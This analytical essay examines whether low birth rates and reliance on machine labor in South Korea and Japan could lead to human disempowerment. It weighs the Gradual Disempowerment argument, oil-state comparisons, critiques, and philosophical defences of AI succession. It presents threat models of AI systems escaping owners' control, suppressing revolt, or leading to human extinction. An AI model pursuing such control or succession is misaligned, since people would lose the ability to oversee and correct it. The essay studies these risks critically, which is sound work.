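If Acemoglu and colleagues are right about the past, their findings weaken one argument for pronatal policy, that fewer births will shrink the economy. But they mainly measure output per working-age adult, and that output must also support children and old people. Under South Korea's projections for 2072, every 100 people of working age would support about 219 people, including themselves, compared with about 141 now. Output per working-age adult would have to rise by 55 percent to keep output per person the same.

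Spread over fifty years, that is about 0.9 percent a year, well within the range of ordinary economic growth. The country would not have to become poorer, but its working-age people would see little of the gain unless productivity grew faster. The government would also have to find a way to pay pensions when more of the income goes to the owners of machines, who make no pension contributions for their robots but can be taxed.

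Low birth rates leave firms with fewer future customers as well as fewer workers. Smith argues that having fewer customers gives employers less reason to invest in robots. This is plausible for companies that sell mainly in their own country, such as a regional supermarket, but much less so for a Korean shipyard that exports most of what it builds.

### Do governments and employers relax?

A finding about output is not enough to predict how governments will respond to it. Officials may not know about it or believe it, and they may want more births for other reasons. If machine labor made governments worry less about low birth rates, their spending on families should stagnate or fall as robots spread.

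South Korea and Japan do not fit that pattern. Public spending on families rose from well below 1 percent of GDP in both countries around 2000 to roughly 1.5 percent in South Korea and 2 percent in Japan by about 2020. Over the same two decades, South Korea became one of the most heavily automated manufacturing countries in the world. At the end of 2023, the Japanese government adopted a plan to spend about ¥3.6 trillion more a year on children and families, and in 2024 South Korea's president declared a national demographic emergency.

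A comparison of South Korea with Japan seems to support the claim slightly better. South Korea has nearly three times as many industrial robots per employee and spends a smaller share of its GDP on families. But it also spends less on social programs in general, which probably explains more of the difference in family spending than robots do.

A weaker effect is still possible. South Korean fertility fell steeply during those years, which gave the government a strong reason to spend more. It might have spent even more if manufacturers had been unable to buy robots. A proper test would compare countries with similar birth rates and incomes but different opportunities to automate, and track what each government did.

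Family spending is also an imperfect measure of how much a government wants births. Some of it pays for childcare so that mothers can go back to work, which helps with a labor shortage. If machines ended the shortage, that motive would weaken even if the government still wanted more children. A government might also cut its programs because they had failed, rather than because it was confident in robots. This could happen in South Korea, where the birth rate kept falling for most of the period in which spending rose.

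Governments do seem to worry about very low fertility in itself. Lutz, Skirbekk and Testa (2006), in *The Low Fertility Trap Hypothesis*, report a United Nations survey in which the government of every country with a total fertility rate of 1.5 or below said its fertility was too low. These countries included Japan, which was already a leading user of industrial robots. Survey answers don't commit a government to anything, so they are weaker evidence of concern than a budget.

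Individual employers had little reason to pay for higher birth rates even before they could buy robots. A child born this year will start work in about twenty years, most likely for someone else, so each firm would rather others paid, as with training. Employers can lobby together for family policy, and they may do so less once they have automated. But they are also likely to lobby for migration, which brings in adult workers immediately.

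People also want more births for reasons unrelated to economic output. In The Daily Wire's *Can Robots Replace Children?*, the former Louisiana governor Bobby Jindal and the political consultant Alex Castellanos grant that AI may keep GDP growing with fewer people, but they still want more children for the sake of families, churches and neighborhoods. They also quote the command in Genesis to be fruitful and multiply. An American opinion piece is weak evidence about policy in Seoul or Tokyo, but it shows that people can accept the economic argument about machines and remain just as worried about low birth rates.

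National security may give governments a stronger reason to want more births. South Korea conscripts young men, so each smaller generation leaves it with fewer soldiers. Drones could weaken this motive too if they took over much of the border guarding. Nations also want children to carry on their language and customs, and machines could less easily replace them in that role.

Strong substitution of machines for labor could lead governments to do more for families. Adserà suggests that they might tax AI, shorten working hours and spend more on removing barriers to having children. Both this response and the relaxation of concern that the hypothesis predicts are only possibilities. The evidence so far somewhat favors the view that governments will stay concerned, mainly because spending rose in two countries that were well placed to rely on robots.

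### The low-fertility trap

Births could stay low without any help from machines. Lutz and colleagues describe three mechanisms by which low fertility might reinforce itself:

1. Fewer girls are born, so a generation later there are fewer potential mothers, and births fall even if each woman has as many children as before.
2. Young people grow up among small families and come to regard a small family as ideal.
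3. Young people compare the income they expect with the standard of living they want. Aging raises the cost of pensions and lowers what the young can expect to keep, while their aspirations continue to rise, so they have fewer children.

The first mechanism is arithmetic. The other two are hypotheses about behavior that Lutz and colleagues proposed for researchers to test. They say they do not necessarily believe fertility will keep falling, but they wanted to challenge forecasters who assumed it would recover without explaining why. At the time, the United Nations projected that countries with very low fertility would return to 1.85 children per woman, although in Italy and Austria each generation of women since those born in the 1930s had had fewer children than the one before. Statistics Korea uses a milder assumption about recovery in its projections.

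The idea of a trap came partly from the demographer Peter McDonald's observation that low-fertility countries fell into two groups, those that had stayed above 1.5 children per woman and those that had dropped below it and remained there. McDonald inferred that keeping fertility above this level is easier than raising it back. Lutz and colleagues agree that the same policy may have less effect once fertility has been very low for some time, though they do not insist on 1.5 as a threshold.

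Later data count against the idea that low fertility is a trap no country can leave. The Czech Republic's fertility rate fell below 1.2 in the late 1990s and was above 1.8 in 2021. Germany's rose from below 1.4 to about 1.6 in 2016. Both have since fallen again, so these recoveries do not show that low fertility corrects itself. South Korea's rate has risen slightly since 2023 but remains far below 1.5. No country has yet returned to replacement level from a rate close to South Korea's, though few have had time to do so.

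Machine labor would affect the three mechanisms differently. It cannot change the number of potential mothers, and it has no obvious effect on how many children people consider ideal. It could weaken the third mechanism if higher output paid for pensions and left the young with more of their earnings, but it could strengthen it if employers automated the jobs in which young people start their careers. Young people's employment has fallen in American jobs exposed to AI, which would be an example of the latter effect if AI turns out to be the cause.

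If the trap is real, low birth rates have their own hysteresis, separate from any effect of machines. The labor shortage would then never end, and employers would keep using machines because workers were still scarce. An observer might mistake this for lock-in, but it would not even count as persistence, because the original reason for using machines would still hold.

### How long a recovery takes

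At a total fertility rate of 0.8, roughly South Korea's current rate, each generation is about 38 percent as large as the last (0.8 divided by the replacement rate of 2.1). A generation of 1,000 people would have about 380 children, 145 grandchildren and 55 great-grandchildren.

The workforce changes much more slowly than births. Suppose a country has no migration and has long had stable births. Women have their children at 30, and everyone works from 20 to 65. In year 0, fertility falls from 2.1 to 0.8. The table compares the workforce if fertility stays at 0.8 with the workforce if fertility returns to 2.1 in year 30.

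| Year | Workforce, fertility stays at 0.8 | Workforce, fertility returns to 2.1 in year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 86 | 86 |
| 50 | 59 | 59 |
| 60 | 40 | 45 |
| 80 | 22 | 38 |

The workforce does not change for the first 20 years, because everyone who reaches working age in that time was born before fertility fell. The recovery in year 30 also takes 20 years to affect the workforce, and it only stops the decline at 38 percent of the original level. The women having children in year 30 come from a generation that was still large, but later mothers come from smaller ones, and replacement fertility only keeps a small generation from shrinking further. Women in a generation 38 percent as large as the original would need to have 5.5 children each to restore the original number of births. A country in this position would have to rely on migration or accept a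 smaller population.

More births also make a labor shortage worse at first. Parents work less while their children are small, and the children need nurses and teachers long before they can work. In Yango's calibration, each child takes up almost a fifth of the household's time. A government that started a very successful pronatal policy today would therefore have more reason to buy machines over the next 20 years, so a country's robot purchases are poor evidence that it has stopped trying to raise its birth rate.

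But the delay is also the best argument that governments will relax. A robot can help before the next election, while a child born today will start paying taxes several elections later. At an interest rate of 5 percent, output worth 100 in twenty years is worth about 38 today. A finance ministry with enough money for one program might choose robots every time without deciding that births no longer matter.

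The delay also affects re-entry. Suppose that when the workforce starts to shrink in year 20, employers in a trade stop hiring beginners and automate as older workers retire. If fertility recovers in year 30, the first larger generation reaches working age in year 50. The youngest people who know the trade are then about 50 and can still teach for fifteen years. If fertility recovers only in year 50, the new workers arrive in year 70, when the youngest people who know the trade are about 70 and have retired.

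## Arguments that dependence leads to AI taking humanity's place

For AI to take humanity's place, people would have to lose control of the machines as well as depend on them. A country could rely on machine labor for centuries while its citizens still decided what the machines do. The best-known argument that automation could lead to this loss of control is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). In that argument, it is enough for companies, governments and individuals to keep choosing whatever works better or costs less, even if no AI system plots against people or suddenly becomes far more capable.

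### Why institutions might stop serving people

The economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well today partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think a more important but less noticeable reason is that institutions need people's work, taxes and cooperation, so a government or company that treats people too badly harms itself.

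In the United States, pay for labor makes up about 60 percent of GDP and consumer spending about 70 percent. Companies therefore need people as both workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which has given them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues believe this helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. Culture has a similar limit, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

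The next premise is that AI can replace people in nearly all these roles. Firms that insist on close human oversight would lose to faster competitors, and a trained AI system can be copied for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers and students would also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, speeding up the change. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, rising pay in Japan or South Korea would not prove that workers there are secure.

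People might lose influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will first compete with teams of humans and AI systems. If these teams are more efficient but their human members mostly defer to the AI, important work could drift away from human values while people still hold all the jobs.

A labor shortage only partly fits this premise. A robot that fills a vacancy replaces nobody, and the remaining workers are scarce, pay taxes and can ask for more. Even in 2072, South Korea would have millions of people of working age, and if nearly all of them had jobs, the government would still need them. The argument applies once machines displace people who want to work. A shortage could hasten this by giving companies a reason to develop better robots, but people would lose influence because of what those robots can do,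 whether or not the shortage had ended.

### How the losses could reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state may not keep the economy in check, because the economy also influences the state. Companies that profit from AI can pay for lobbying and advertising, win friendlier rules and then earn more, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

A remedy can also create a new form of dependence. If machines did most of the work, the government could tax their owners to pay everyone an income. Nobody would go hungry, but citizens would depend on the government for money, and it would no longer need their taxes. This is a good objection to treating a basic income as a complete solution. It does not show that a government would abuse its new leverage, since voters could still remove that government from office.

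Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

### Why the loss might be permanent

Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of influence to be effectively irreversible. AI-run security forces could detect and stop a revolt before it threatened anyone, and laws written with AI could become too complicated for people to challenge. They think people can still intervene now, for instance by taxing AI revenue, restricting what AI systems may own, or building AI delegates that represent people's interests. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary, because the more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it.

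The premise that people could never regain their influence is the weakest, because most of the argument explains why influence would fall and much less of it explains why the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as requiring both a loss of meaningful influence and the permanent absence of any realistic way to restore it.

People can regain influence without returning to the jobs that machines have taken over. Voters who cannot weld can still elect a government that transfers the welding robots to a new owner or changes what they build. A country can therefore depend irreversibly on machine labor and still change who holds power. Such dependence makes that change harder mainly because people who do no necessary work cannot threaten to strike.

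*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives a more specific reason why dependence would be permanent. Officials regard human judgment as slow and expensive, so they bypass it. People then get less practice at making decisions, which makes bypassing them seem even more sensible, until nobody has the expertise or standing to contest what AI systems decide. This kind of deskilling in government is plausible, but the studies of pilots and doctors don't estimate how long it would take. A parliament could also slow it fairly cheaply by paying some people to keep practicing, as the US Navy did with celestial navigation.

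Gradual disempowerment also lacks a precise definition. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) accepts the danger but calls for a formal framework, partly because small losses of control may go unnoticed until people have given up their authority. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but they do not say what levels would be critical.

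Their definitions of alignment and disempowerment can also be confused. They call an institution aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want, and they call people disempowered when those people cannot command resources or influence outcomes. A generous dictator could satisfy people who have no influence, so evidence that institutions treat people well is not evidence that people control those institutions.

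### The comparison with oil states

Political scientists call governments funded mostly by something other than their citizens' work rentier states, and most of them sell oil. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine argue that AI would give governments everywhere similar incentives. A state funded by taxes on a few AI companies would gain no extra revenue by educating its citizens, and those citizens would have little bargaining power.

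Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

Some governments that live on oil still provide for their people. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI before governments lose interest in their citizens, claims that most people in states such as Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. For Oman, this conflicts with figures from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000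 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most of its people remained extremely poor.

Eibl and Hertog argue that such differences arise because rulers spend more on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would protect people from a government with advanced AI, since surveillance and autonomous drones could make a revolt hopeless.

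### Does oil money undermine democracy?

The statistical evidence is mixed. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over time and found that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with a decline in democracy. The book *Crude Democracy* argues that resource wealth can promote both democracy and autocracy, through different mechanisms.

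Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data, which went back to 1800, and found that the relationship had changed around 1980. Until the 1970s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalized the industry or negotiated better contracts. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often when only larger producers counted as oil states.

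This supports Drago and Laine's argument, because oil became politically harmful only once governments received the money. But the oil evidence mostly explains why autocracies stayed autocratic. Japan and South Korea are already democracies, so they need a different comparison.

In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) compared each of 12 oil countries with a weighted mix of similar countries, starting when the oil country's discoveries peaked. On average, democracy was 8 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. India and Colombia, which had been highly democratic before the peak, showed no significant change. Two countries are limited evidence, but the result suggests that an established democracy can resist the incentives Drago and Laine describe.

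Proponents of this argument cite Norway as the main exception. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil, and it now has a sovereign wealth fund of more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Yet about 70 percent of its government's revenue comes from other sources, including taxes on people who work. Norway is evidence that democracy can coexist with a great deal of resource income, but no country has tested whether democracy would survive if nobody's work mattered.

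Oil states still need people in their armies and ministries, whereas AI systems might eventually fill these positions. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and the workers for them. Countries tend to become more democratic after their oil production begins to decline, so the political effect of oil seems partly reversible. An AI industry, however, would not decline for lack of a natural resource.

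An oil state doesn't need its own people as customers because it sells abroad, but not every country can do this at once. Drago and Laine answer that companies, governments and very rich people could trade among themselves. This seems possible, but such an economy would be very different from one in which robots fill vacancies in care homes and warehouses.

### Jedlička's critique

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, rejects the idea that society would slide into disempowerment with little resistance. He criticizes Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who expects smaller harms from AI to accumulate until society collapses. He accuses them of technological determinism, the view that technology largely follows its own course and society has to adapt. He acknowledges that both consider politics, culture and the economy as well as technology, but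 he thinks they include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out feedback that slows or reverses a change.

People act on what they expect to happen. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, workers who expect AI to make them powerless may organize while they still have power, so predicting disempowerment could help prevent it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point when society's anticipation of advanced AI becomes strong enough to redirect its development.

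He expects conflict between people whose incomes depend on AI and people who have lost jobs or independence because of it. His precedents are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines. A more recent case is the Writers Guild of America, which demanded rules on AI to protect its members in 2023. Many workers who now feel threatened are highly skilled and may be better at organizing than the Luddites were.

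These precedents are better evidence that people will fight automation than that they can reverse it. Jedlička grants that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The screenwriters had more leverage, partly because studios still needed their scripts. Such resistance works best before machines can do the job, so people could fight hard at first and still lose influence later.

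Jedlička also slightly overstates what the original argument leaves out. Kulveit and colleagues consider protests and state regulation of markets, and give reasons to expect both to fail. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether resistance would succeed. Neither has strong evidence, because past rebels faced human soldiers and past employers still needed human workers.

### Differences between countries

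Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because he expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results in the European Union, China and the United States. The European Union has stronger traditions of workers' rights and social security, which may help it absorb job losses. In China, the Communist Party can control both the use of AI and what people hear about it. The United States has relied more on voluntary rules.

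Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries which limit AI will fall behind those that do not, so that people will have the least power in the countries with the most powerful economies. But a country can fall behind and still govern itself, as many countries with a small fraction of America's income per person do today. Disempowerment would be global only if richer countries also conquered, bought up or otherwise dominated the more cautious ones, which is possible but is a separate premise.

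Personal relationships with machines could make AI more or less likely to take humanity's place. Jedlička cites Nozawa and colleagues, who found that children formed strong bonds with robots within days, even though the robots could not speak. People who grow up with robots might defend them politically, while others might rebel against machines that seem to limit their freedom.

### Path dependence can protect people too

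Jedlička accepts that early choices can be hard to reverse. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, for example, settled a conflict over the width of railway tracks and shaped the industry afterward. He uses path dependence to explain why countries may develop differently. The idea also implies, though he does not say so, that protections for people can become entrenched, just as machines can.

Suppose a law requires a doctor to approve every prescription that an AI system proposes. Medical schools then keep training doctors, patients expect to see one, and the doctors' association defends the law. Each of these makes the others more worthwhile, which is an example of increasing returns. Workers could use their present bargaining power to get such a law passed, and the law might outlast that power. This is a good reason to act early, as *Position* recommends for taxes on AI. Acting early may be easier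 in a country short of workers, where employees are in demand and few have yet lost their jobs to machines.

Jedlička concedes that a failed uprising could strengthen the people in power for decades. He also concedes that society could follow the path Kulveit and colleagues describe for a long time before unrest broke out, and that people could lose control permanently even while living peacefully alongside AI. He does not claim to predict which path is most likely. His critique therefore gives good reasons to expect a rougher and less uniform process, but weaker reasons to expect a good outcome.

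### Three possible end states

"AI takes humanity's place" could describe several futures, and dependence on machine labor is not enough for any of them.

| End state | Who decides | What it needs besides dependence |
|---|---|---|
| A small population owns and directs the machines | People | Births stay low, AI systems obey their owners, and people keep their property |
| People are provided for but powerless | A few people, or AI systems | Others cannot regain control, and whoever decides keeps providing for them |
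| No people remain | AI systems, if anyone | People die out everywhere, and machines can maintain themselves |

A small population that owns its machines has not been replaced by AI. If South Korea had 5 million people and they all shared ownership of its robots, they might be among the richest and freest people in history. If a few families owned everything, most people could be powerless, but other people would be to blame. One chapter of The Intelligence Curse warns that today's power structures could become "permanent and frozen". That would be a disaster for most people, but AI would take humanity's place only if the owners also handed their decisions over to it.

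Powerlessness can take several forms. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), the philosopher Bales distinguishes domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people, from incapacitation, in which they undermine people's power to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, AI systems play the key role in deciding humanity's future. A comfortable population could be disenfranchised without feeling dominated, and so might be slow to object.

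This comfortable future is in some tension with the argument used to predict it. If institutions look after people only because they need them, people whom nobody needs would not stay comfortable for long. If AI systems or their owners would keep providing for them anyway, institutions have reasons other than need to treat people well. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that need is only part of the explanation, and that people might stay prosperous for a while after losing influence. But the stronger the other reasons are, such as affection, law or AI systems designed to care about people, the less we can conclude from people's loss of economic importance.

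Much more would have to happen for all people to disappear. They could disappear if births stayed low everywhere. At a total fertility rate of 0.8 and without migration, South Korea's population would shrink to roughly 3,000 after ten generations, or about 300 years. Every attempt to reverse the decline during that time would have to fail, and every other country would have to decline the same way. A shrinking population also leaves more housing and land for each family, which might raise births again.

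Machines could replace people faster by taking the resources people live on. Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Korinek and Stiglitz, who consider a future in which competition from AI makes basic necessities unaffordable and people are too weak to defend their property. They also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50 percent chance, based on his own judgment, that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He put most of this probability on a handover between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. In his account, automated industries first become able to sustain themselves without people, and then pollution, resource depletion or war kills everyone. The robots Japan uses today are very far from being able to sustain an economy on their own.

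### Can votes and ownership survive without work?

Retired people show that a person can have political power without a job. They keep their votes, savings and legal rights, and their pensions do not depend on whether an employer still needs them. Governments often treat them with great care. In Japan, people in their sixties vote at roughly twice the rate of people in their twenties, and people over 60 own more than half of households' financial assets.

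Institutions support retired people, which is good evidence against the claim that they care only about productive people. But retired people live among workers who pay taxes, staff the police and expect to grow old themselves. A government that abolished pensions would also anger retired people's children. If nobody worked, there would be no workers to share retired people's interests and keep the state running. The treatment of retired people is therefore weak evidence of how an entire society without jobs would be treated, though it is a good guide for a jobless minority.

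*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents with human owners, argues that people will keep the power to vote and regulate AI, and could use it to redistribute income, especially to those who lose their jobs. The southern farm workers whom machines displaced likewise gained political rights even as their labor lost its value. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* predicts instead that people will keep their voting rights while real power moves elsewhere.

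An observer could tell whether voters still control AI systems by checking whether election results change how those systems run. Counting elections or eligible voters would not show this. If a party wins an election by promising to switch off an automated benefits system, and the system is still running four years later because nobody knows how to manage without it, voters have lost some of their power. If the government switches it off, or keeps it but changes its rules, voters are still in charge.

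Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. English landowners began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. In an invented example, a family owns 1 percent of an economy's wealth, and its wealth grows by 3 percent a year while total wealth grows by 10 percent. After 30 years the family is more than twice as rich, but its share has fallen to about 0.14 percent.

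But the English landowners lost out to other people, so the example shows how ownership moves between humans. AI systems could gain at humanity's expense only if they owned property themselves or their nominal owners stopped controlling them. *How to Count AIs* points out that a human owner has little reason to let an AI system spend the company's assets on the system's own projects. This is reassuring only as long as the owner can tell what the system is doing.

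Public ownership could help people without family wealth. At an annual return of 3 percent, Norway's fund would yield about $9,000 per person, which is useful but far too little to live on there. The fund would have to be several times larger to replace wages. Japan and South Korea have decades to build up such funds, but their aging populations will also need a lot of money for pensions and care.

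### Is it wrong to close off the way back?

Someone could accept all these risks and still ask who would be wronged. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that if people start with just holdings and make only just transfers, any resulting distribution is just. He was writing about property, but a defender of succession could extend the idea. An employer buys a robot because nobody applied for the job. A couple decides not to have children. Voters let an AI system run an agency because it works better. If nobody used force or fraud at any step, it is difficult to identify anyone who was wronged.

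Others defend replacement on the basis of its outcome rather than human consent. Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), imagined intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) went further, arguing that if people could create artificial beings with much better lives than their own, they would have strong moral reason to let those beings replace humanity.

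Shiller's argument depends on the replacements having lives that go well or badly for them. Kulveit and colleagues mention Nick Bostrom's warning about a civilization that keeps growing after it has eliminated consciousness, which he called a "Disneyland with no children". A society that let machines without consciousness take its place would have given up everything of value by mistake.

The argument from consent also fails to account for how people can agree to each step without agreeing to the result. The economist Alfred Kahn described this problem in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), using the example of Ithaca, New York, which lost its passenger railway. Travelers mostly chose cars, buses or planes and took the train only in bad weather. Each choice was reasonable, but together they left the railway without enough income, and nobody asked the townspeople whether they would pay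 to keep it. Similarly, an employer's decision to buy one robot implies little consent to AI taking humanity's place.

Later generations have not consented to this dependence. Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* that people must act so that genuine human life can continue on Earth, and that the present generation has no right to gamble with humanity's existence, even if everyone alive agrees. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, records one speaker's more practical objection that marginalizing people too early in favor of artificial minds could cause catastrophic errors from which nobody can recover.

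A defender can reply that every generation closes off options for the next. People alive today never agreed to depend on electricity, for example. A defender can also cite what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Different policies lead different people to meet and have children, so someone born into a society that AI systems run would probably never have existed in any other. If her life is worth living, she can hardly claim that the decision made her worse off.

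These replies work fairly well for the loss of a particular trade or technology, but less well for the loss of political control. People who inherit a dependence on electricity can still change nearly everything else about their lives, whereas people who inherit permanent disempowerment cannot correct that mistake or any later one. Leaving them in that position seems objectionable even if they owe their existence to it, just as it would be wrong to bring children into the world as slaves whose lives were barely worth living.

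Waiting also lets a society choose succession in a hundred years, when it may know whether machines are conscious, whereas a handover of control cannot be reversed. If Shiller is right about how good artificial lives could be, delay would lose some of that good, but the loss would have to be very large to justify an irreversible decision under this much uncertainty.

It is less clear how much people alive today must do to preserve the choice. Nobody wrongs a future generation by declining to have a child or become a welder, so the argument from consent is fairly strong when applied to falling births and automated jobs. It is much weaker when a majority hands the army or the courts to AI systems, because that decision also binds people who voted against it and children who could not vote.
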